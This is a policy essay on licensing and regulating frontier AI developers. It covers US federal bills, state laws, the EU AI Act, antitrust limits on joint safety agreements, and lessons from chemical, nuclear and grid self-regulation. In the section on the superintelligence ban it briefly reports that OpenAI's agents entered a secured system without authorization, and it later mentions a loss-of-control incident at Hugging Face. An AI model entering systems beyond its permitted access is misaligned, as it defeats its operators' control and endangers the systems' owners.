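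thezvi notes that the major labs already test their models before release, so a duty to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences. The post agrees with Amodei that obeying the new law shouldn't protect a company from liability. This matters more under a license than under most rules, because a developer whose model hurt someone could otherwise argue that the government had approved it.

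The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. It would allow no one to build superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Once the bill's pause on other advanced AI ended, developers would need a license, in the form of federal approval, before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

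It isn't clear how many models would be left to license. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to enter secured systems without authorization, according to Crowell & Moring. OpenAI's agents entered such a system in July. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover models that already exist.

| | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's principles | Superintelligence ban |
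|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Frontier developers, with capability thresholds still to come | Advanced AI, with a ban on superintelligence |
| Stage | Training, internal use and release | Training, internal use and release | Development during the pause, deployment afterwards |
| Evidence | Risk reports, audits and outside assessments | Risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators | Model review under rules still to come |
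| Who decides | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | A qualified agency | A new federal department |
| Timing | No wait before release, orders of 45 and 90 days | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build its successor | Pause until the rules are ready |
| Sanction | Up to $10 million a day for breaking an order, or prison | Blocked training, use or release | Up to 20 years in prison, or dissolution of the company |
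| License? | No | Yes, if developers must wait for approval | Yes, after the pause |

The last sanction, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," would require a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

### Capture and fixed costs

Sacks's objection about fixed costs applies most to smaller companies. If tests, lawyers and security cost $50 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $500 million. The usual response is to exempt small companies. In June, Anthropic proposed rules only for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

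A developer counts as large under the FRONTIER Act only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test. A lab that spent $10 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would therefore not face the audits, though it would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders.

Sacks has some historical support. The Civil Aeronautics Board used to decide which airlines could fly between American cities. From 1950 to 1974 it granted none of the 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the main scheduled market. But the board was supposed to consider whether the public needed another airline, and the existing airlines could argue that it didn't. The FAA, by contrast, certifies aircraft based on whether they are safe. Congress could forbid an AI agency to consider whether the market has room for another developer. Large companies could still lobby for tests that suited them,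 much as the steel pipe makers packed the vote on the electrical code.

According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok answers the charge of regulatory capture by arguing that real capture happens over years and mostly in private, while AI rules are being debated publicly and the public is wary of the industry. This is a fair defense of a bill that Congress debates publicly. It is less reassuring about an agency's decisions ten years later, when few people outside the industry may be paying attention. Even now, some of the drafting happens in private. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it.

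### Thresholds that go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it would halve three times in two years, and a model needing 1.25 × 10^25 operations could then match one that needs 10^26 today. The later model would be just as dangerous but fall well below the threshold.

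The FRONTIER Act allows officials to raise its compute threshold but not to lower it. This spares smaller developers as computing gets cheaper, but it is a serious flaw if models can gain dangerous abilities with less compute. The act also directs officials to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, though these are mostly a reason to lower the threshold. Anthropic's June proposal is better on this point, with a review at least once a year and an eventual move to capability thresholds.

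Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 proposal for disclosure without licensing, would instead cover companies based on their annual spending on AI research. Accountants can check spending fairly easily, and a rich company wouldn't escape the law just by training its models efficiently. But a spending test would miss a small company that cheaply copied a dangerous ability from someone else's model.

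A law could use computing power or spending to decide who must test a model, and the test results to decide who needs approval. The agency would also need the power to require a review of a smaller model when it had evidence of danger.

### Free-speech claims

A developer could argue that a license to release a model is a prior restraint, a government veto on speech before anyone hears it, which courts rarely allow. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court sided with a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code without an export license. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is weak precedent, but it shows that judges can take the argument seriously.

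The free-speech argument is stronger for publishing research or model weights than for training, since a company that trains a model in its own data center isn't yet addressing anyone. But weights mainly make a machine work, and the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida said she wasn't prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, though her preliminary view doesn't settle the question.

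If a court did treat a release as speech, the agency's procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film board had to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and allow prompt review by a court. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders meet only some of these conditions. The Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing, but until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims against a provisional one. Congress could reduce the legal risk by adding faster review and by telling the agency to consider a model's dangerous abilities but not the opinions in its output.

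### A regulator without expertise

Aviation, Amodei's own example, also shows how licensing can fail. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. They know the plane better than most government inspectors could, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

On the 737 MAX, Boeing installed software that could push the plane's nose down. An early design let it move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and Boeing later raised this to about 2.5 degrees. Some FAA officials who needed to know about the change didn't learn of it. The software also relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots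 had deceived the FAA about the software.

The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before its two crashes. An AI agency could be in a weaker position than the FAA, because engineers understand why aircraft fly much better than anyone understands why a model behaves as it does. Still, while licensing didn't prevent the crashes, it let the FAA ground the plane. The agency did so only after the second crash, and kept the plane grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software. Congress then required manufacturers to disclose more safety information and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

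The FRONTIER Act's verification organizations would be outsiders, which improves on Boeing's arrangement. They would have to show their independence from the AI industry. They could also lose their licenses if a model they had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had warned the developer and proposed a sufficient remedy. But the developer would choose and presumably pay its assessor, and the bill protects assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. If the agency assigned the assessors and paid them from a fee on developers, they would have less reason to please the companies they assess. The agency would still need some experts of its own to notice when an assessor was wrong.

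### If Congress passes nothing

Without a statute, the government can still test models that companies volunteer. Trump signed an order in June that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Officials who test enough models this way would gain some of the expertise a licensing agency needs, but developers can decline to take part.

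Federal agencies can also refuse to buy a model that hasn't passed a test, which amounts to requiring a license to sell to the government. This would influence only companies that want federal contracts. The Commerce Department could issue another export-control directive.

Developers could do more themselves. Amodei wrote in September that companies should set standards together while they wait for laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Joint standards would bring back the antitrust problem if they delayed anyone's products. A single company could avoid most of that problem by signing a contract that bars it from releasing a model without an outside evaluator's approval. No competitor would be a party to the contract, and the evaluator could sue if the company breached it. The published terms for METR and Apollo Research give neither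 of them such a veto. A company that granted one would have something close to a license, except that it would choose its own licensor and could decline to renew the contract.

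## What states and the European Union can do while Washington deregulates

No federal statute prevents a state from licensing AI developers. California would be the obvious place to start, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. But the frontier AI laws that states have passed so far deal with disclosure and incident reports, and the Trump administration objects even to those. The European Union has gone further and can order a developer to take a model off the European market.

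### What can displace a state law

Preemption, when federal law displaces state law, usually requires an act of Congress. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* cites the Airline Deregulation Act, which expressly forbids states to regulate airlines' prices, routes and services. A court can also find a state law preempted because it conflicts with a federal one, for instance when a company can't obey both. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given it the authority. The president can't preempt state law with an executive order alone, so Executive Order 14365 left every state AI law in force.

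On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about laws like Colorado's AI Act. The statement would treat such laws as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. EPIC probably has the better argument, because a policy statement doesn't bind the courts and Congress has passed no general scheme for AI models that a state law could conflict with. Colorado had already repealed its act by then (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

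The federal government can discourage a state from regulating AI by threatening to withhold money, even if the state's law stays in force. Trump's order threatened to withhold some of the money in a broadband program, which is worth $42.5 billion in total according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Congress decides what conditions to attach to federal money, so a state that lost funds could sue, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to. But a lawsuit can take years, and a legislator who wants rural broadband now may drop an AI bill rather than wait for the result.

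### Votes in Congress and suits in court

In 2025 House Republicans put a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, Broadband Breakfast reports. Supporters of preemption tried again with the annual defense bill and gave up in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* notes that neither attempt included a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws. The 99 to 1 vote is therefore stronger evidence that senators oppose preemption without such a standard than that they oppose preemption altogether.

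The administration may have achieved more by going to court. In a January memo, the Justice Department said it planned to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. In April, xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act, which required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring and health care. The company argued it would have to retrain its Grok model to express the state's views, and that Colorado was regulating conduct far beyond its borders. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, claiming the law itself compelled and authorized discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*.

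Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. The lawsuit was probably only part of the reason, because Polis had misgivings when he signed the original law in 2024 and legislators had already postponed it once.

In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI in another case challenging Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

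The law firm Alston & Bird expected the Justice Department to challenge California's and New York's frontier laws too, but the department appears not to have sued over either. Those cases would be harder to win, since a duty to report accidents doesn't discriminate against anyone. The argument that state laws burden interstate commerce has also been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from pigs whose mothers live in very small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states.

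A developer could claim that forced disclosure violates its freedom of speech. Retailers made that claim against a New York law that makes businesses tell customers when they use personal data to set an individual price. A federal judge dismissed it because the notice was factual and uncontroversial, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Recent AI Regulatory Developments in the United States*, and the retailers appealed. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. A report that someone stole a model's weights looks more like the price notice, but a developer's opinion of its own catastrophic risks may look more like the moderation report.

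### The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause

Trahan and Obernolte's June draft combined federal safety rules with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this would turn a federal floor, which lets states add stricter rules, into a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. In a letter quoted by Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the ban.

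The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Section 9(b) of the House text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the use of AI and set conditions for their own purchases.

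The clause would also block most state licenses, because its part on audits covers any requirement that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" in connection with training or releasing a model, if the requirement is meant to reduce catastrophic risk.

Some developers would escape both state and federal rules. The act's duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds or owns a model. A company that trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the act, and a state couldn't make it publish its safety tests either. As training becomes more efficient, more of the dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

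State laws could also be blocked before federal rules replace them, because large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks, while section 9 has no delayed start. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready, though it otherwise praised the bill. The bill forbids states to enforce such laws as well as to adopt them, which weakens the argument a state might make that a law already on the books doesn't impose a "new" obligation. The Office of Rep. Trahan also names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the bill's targets. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, finds this ironic because the act drew on the California and New York laws, according to The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest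 Issue of 2027*.

On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would change the clause so that the federal act would override weaker state laws but not those that protect people better. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

Courts may have trouble deciding which law protects people better. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours. If a court compared the rules one at a time, California would keep its 24-hour deadline and lose the 15-day one. If it compared the laws as a whole, it would have to decide whether California's faster emergency reporting outweighs its slower reporting of other incidents.

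States will probably have time to pass more laws before Congress settles this. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, both Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's HB 286, and Alan Butler, EPIC's director, doubted at a December 1 debate that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in the coming session. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November. Fiefia's career suggests, however, that party is a poor guide to a state legislator's views on AI.

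### How near the state laws come to a license

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Center Forward (2026) lists its main duties as publishing risk assessments and safety disclosures, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it, but no official has to approve the framework. The legislature removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

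Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would probably not count. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it would improve on California's law in this respect even if it barred states from setting stricter rules.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties in the millions for repeat violations, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek those penalties, as ML Strategies notes. Legislators originally voted to ban the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that ban from the final version. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar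 ban. Neither ban was a license, because developers would have judged the risk themselves before answering to the state.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions that Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the June draft in Congress. Trahan's office calls the bill closely related to the California and New York laws and expects the same clause to displace it, which suggests that the bill imposes similar duties.

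Two other California proposals concern the people who check developers. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private organizations that certify AI models as acceptably safe. Developers could still sell a model without a certificate, but having one would give them a defense if someone sued over an injury the model caused. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enroll with the state and meet standards of independence before conducting audits required by state law. Because SB 53 requires no audits, the bill would do little for frontier models unless the state also made their developers hire an auditor.

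| State measure | What it asks for | Must a developer wait for approval? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Published framework, risk reports, incident reports | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Similar, with reports within 72 hours | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | Apparently similar | Apparently not |
| SB 813, California (as introduced) | Optional certificate from a private verifier | No, but a certificate brings legal protection |
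| AB 1405, California (proposed) | Enrollment of auditors | No |

SB 813 is the closest to a license because an outsider would judge whether a model is safe enough. It would also reward developers with protection from lawsuits. Amodei opposes giving companies that protection merely for obeying the law.

### When a state can shield an agreement between competitors

States can also help with the antitrust problem, at least in theory. To keep prices up in the 1940 season, a California program let raisin growers freely sell only 30 percent of their crop and required them to put the rest into pools run by the program. If the growers had arranged this themselves, it would have been a cartel. But in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court found no violation of the Sherman Act, because the act restrains private parties and not a state acting as a sovereign. This protection is called state-action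 immunity. The Court upheld the program even though more than 90 percent of the raisins went to buyers outside California.

Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), a state can shield competitors from federal antitrust law only if it clearly expresses a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what the private parties do. California required wine merchants to follow prices that producers had filed, but no official checked whether the prices were reasonable, so the scheme failed the second condition.

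The Court applied the same condition to a state agency in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Practicing dentists held six of the board's eight seats. The board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists, who charged less than dentists, to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates needs supervision from someone who isn't. The supervisor must actually review the substance of a decision and be able to veto or change it.

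Suppose California enacted SB 813, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then agreed, with a certified verifier's approval, to wait 60 days before letting a new model help build its successor. The agreement would probably fail the condition on state policy, because SB 813 would authorize verifiers to assess models but would not authorize rivals to coordinate a delay. In *FTC v. Phoebe Putney* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a general power to buy hospitals did not include permission to create a local monopoly.

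The agreement would also have trouble meeting the supervision requirement. The attorney general would approve each verifier and could withdraw the approval, but wouldn't necessarily examine the 60-day wait. That resembles arrangements the Court has found insufficient, in which officials had the power to intervene but didn't use it.

California could write a law that meets both conditions. The law would expressly allow developers to agree on waiting periods and require an agency without ties to them to examine each agreement, change or reject it if necessary, and check later whether it still made sense. The immunity would then block federal antitrust claims like those in *Buist*, including claims by private plaintiffs. But the agency would need much of the expertise of a licensing agency. If California could build such an agency, it might find it simpler to order the wait itself, since developers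 that obey an order don't need to agree on anything.

Developers hardly need the immunity for ordinary certification, because each would hire its own verifier and make no promise to its rivals. The danger would arise if developers jointly chose the verifier's standards, as the steel pipe makers did with the electrical code.

### The EU's common rules

The EU's AI Act puts every covered developer under the same duties without requiring developers to agree among themselves. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious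 incidents and protect the model from theft.

The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to show how developers can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. Under its safety chapter, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on a new model and should go ahead only if the developer finds the systemic risks acceptable. The developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious security breach within five.

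Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the act, but it can show compliance in another way. This legal obligation makes the code stronger than the Seoul commitments, which also asked companies to stop if risks were too high. Each developer still proposes its own threshold for acceptable risk, but a regulator can challenge it.

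Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model, and it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

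The Commission can order a model withdrawn, but it does not license models before release. It has had this power for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how readily it will use the power against a large American company.

### Safety agreements under EU competition law

Developers that want to go beyond the act by agreeing among themselves face Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's counterpart to Section 1 of the Sherman Act. It specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development," which describes a pacing agreement rather well. However, Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

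- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit
- the restrictions are indispensable to achieving it
- the members don't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products

Companies judge for themselves whether they qualify and must prove it if someone challenges them.

In a decision published in 2000, the Commission approved an agreement in which washing-machine makers with over 90 percent of European sales promised to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient machines. The Commission accepted that buyers might pay more, but estimated that the benefits to society from lower pollution were more than seven times the extra cost. An American court would have struggled to accept that argument after *Professional Engineers*. The case is encouraging for developers that agree not to release models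 that fail a common safety test, because they too would withdraw the worst products and still compete over the rest.

The Commission has been much harsher on agreements that hold back a safer technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. Like the American carmakers' case, this one resembles an agreement to use a single monitoring method more than it resembles a pause.

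A general halt to training would probably fail. The developers would have to show that no milder restriction could achieve the same safety, and the Commission could respond that the AI Act already requires each of them to reduce systemic risks. A short wait tied to a specific danger would have a better chance. The condition on consumers may also be easier to meet than it looks, because a catastrophe would harm people who use AI too.

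EU officials may not currently favor such an agreement. The EU's top antitrust enforcer has argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Even a successful defense under Article 101(3) wouldn't protect an American developer from a lawsuit in California.

### How far the EU's rules reach

The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Some supporters expect it to bind developers worldwide, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules, and it often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product.

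The argument that EU rules also protect Americans is convincing for some duties. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so when it tests the model for the EU, it also learns whether the model is dangerous to Americans. Nor can it secure the model's weights against theft for Europeans alone. The argument is less convincing for safeguards on a finished model, because a company can switch them on only for users in Europe.

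A company can also withhold its products from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with a new version of its Llama model, blaming the unpredictable regulatory environment. Losing Europe permanently would cost most developers too much, but a delay of a few months might not. Washington can add pressure through trade policy, as it did in August 2025 when Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

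The act's most serious limit is its weak coverage of models that developers use only internally. It mainly covers models that developers put on the European market, and it excludes military uses and much of the research and testing before release. The code asks signatories to manage risks throughout development, but a developer could still keep its most capable model in an American data center and use it only to build the next one. The Commission would have little power over that model until the company offered it, or something built with it, to Europeans.

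## Whether self-regulation works without the law behind it

Much of what AI developers do with models inside their own data centers falls outside any law, so any rules for that work would have to come from the developers. Under self-regulation, an industry writes rules and enforces them on its own members. Other industries have tried this for decades, and their record suggests the hypothesis that companies keep common safety rules when a public authority can punish them for breaking the rules or credibly threatens to regulate them if they do.

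A regulator that can fine a company gives it a reason to comply as long as inspections continue. The threat of a future law gives a whole industry a reason to behave well, but only while companies believe the law might pass. The hypothesis that self-regulation needs the law behind it would be doubtful if companies often followed expensive rules with no authority behind them, or often broke them under a strong one.

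### How a threat can produce restraint

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model the threat of regulation as a game in three stages. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organize and lobby for a law, which costs them time and money. If they do, the companies lobby against them and the government sets a rule. In the last stage, the companies make and sell their products under whatever limits apply.

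The companies cut pollution to keep consumers from campaigning for a strict law. To simplify the model, suppose such a law would be worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 30 and certainly succeed. If companies voluntarily provide safety worth 70, a campaign would gain the public only another 30, which is no more than it costs, so nobody campaigns. If a campaign cost 100, companies could do nothing and still not face one. If it cost 5, they would have to provide 95 to prevent it, and they might prefer to fight the law.

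A campaign can also fail. If p is its chance of success and V is the value of the safety companies already provide, a campaign costing 30 is worthwhile only when p(100 − V) is greater than 30. When success is certain, companies must provide 70 to prevent a campaign. When p is 0.5 they must provide only 40, and when it is 0.3 or less they need not provide any. A president who is expected to veto new rules lowers p, so by this reasoning he weakens the rules that companies adopt voluntarily.

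Companies in the model restrain themselves more easily if they can coordinate, because each would rather have the others pay to prevent regulation. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favor an antitrust policy that lets industries agree on voluntary pollution cuts. They believed American law already allowed such agreements, but that seems optimistic for any that also limit output.

The economists tested the theory on 17 toxic chemicals. American emissions of these chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation limited them. They measured the threat of regulation in each state by the share of its residents who belonged to two environmental groups. States with higher membership had lower emissions for each dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. Because pollution might itself affect who joins such groups or where they live, they replaced each state's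 actual membership with a prediction based on factors such as education and voting. This helps, but states with more educated residents may also attract cleaner factories.

The cuts weren't entirely voluntary either, because a 1986 law had required factories to report their emissions. When the government published the first figures in 1989, the companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value in a day. The companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than their competitors did. Investors and neighbors could identify polluters and put pressure on them because the law required the reports.

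In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied whether companies that promise to police themselves follow through, using American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some sites had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under a policy that reduces penalties for companies that find and correct them. Sites were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a poor record of obeying the law.

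Sites were also more likely to keep the commitment if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment, which fits the hypothesis badly. A company that promises under threat may mainly want the threat to go away. This suggests that frequent inspection does more good than threatening companies into signing. But regulators choose which sites to inspect, so some of the difference may come from the sites themselves. Every site was also subject to a binding law throughout, so the study only shows how self-regulation works when added to law.

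### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without sanctions. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

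Members had to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce their waste continually, for example, but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but in the program's first decade it never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

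King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the program with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and line of business.

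Members polluted more than similar companies when the program began, and they improved more slowly than nonmembers afterwards. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while nonmembers sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have shifted scrutiny from its members to other companies.

The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that the program didn't help them. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies only on companies that joined or left, and few did. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. But a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted about 16 percent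 more than comparable plants.

But the same two economists found that members had far fewer accidents than comparable plants. If that is right, companies may follow safety rules even without sanctions when breaking them hurts the company directly. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and may kill its employees, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

The association later strengthened the program. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Members then had to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The trade journalist Basta called the mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable" and thought the chemical industry was ahead of other manufacturers.

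King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. He says a government report credited his research with helping to improve Responsible Care. But a certificate shows that a company has a system for managing pollution, not that it pollutes less, so an auditor who checks procedures can still approve a plant with disappointing results.

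### Nuclear power

In December 1979, nine months after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, American nuclear utilities founded a much tougher body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers and managers from other utilities, who run similar plants and know where problems are likely to be hidden. The team spends about two weeks watching operators work, and INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The ratings are confidential, but the chief executives hear them at a meeting with their peers, where a bad score is embarrassing. A bad score is also expensive, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

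The utilities have other reasons to care about one another's mistakes. An accident at any plant could lead the public to demand that all of them close. Since the 1970s, federal law has required every operator to help pay the damages if another operator's reactor has a very costly accident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs this system with its power to license reactors and close them. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Philadelphia Electric Company proposed a recovery plan, but in January 1988 INPO's president told the company that the plan didn't address senior management's failures, and he shared his assessment with the NRC. The company's top executives soon left, and the plant stayed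 closed for about two years.

INPO's peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom until a regulator stopped the company from earning money there. But the NRC also benefited from INPO's knowledge of the company's management. By 2000, INPO had revealed its assessments to the NRC only twice, according to King and Lenox. It may not need to do so often, because a utility that knows INPO could go to the NRC has a reason to listen earlier.

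Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, considers it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and emergency reactor shutdowns did become much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also wrote many new rules after Three Mile Island. Two inspectors can also miss the same problem. Both INPO and the NRC missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold back the pressure.

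### The power grid

The electric grid has operated under both voluntary and mandatory rules, so the two can be compared. After a blackout in 1965, utilities formed a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote standards for keeping the grid stable but could not fine companies that ignored them.

On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that a utility, FirstEnergy, hadn't cut back far enough. A software failure had disabled the alarms in its control room, so its operators didn't realize how serious the problem was. The outage spread and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A task force from the two countries found that FirstEnergy had broken several voluntary standards, and it recommended making the standards mandatory.

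The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) had been asking Congress since the 1990s to make its reliability standards mandatory. Its members could see that a careless utility endangered the careful ones, and that competition was making utilities less willing to spend money on their neighbors' reliability. Congress agreed in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC still writes the standards, but a federal agency must approve them, and since June 2007 companies have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking one. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the year before.

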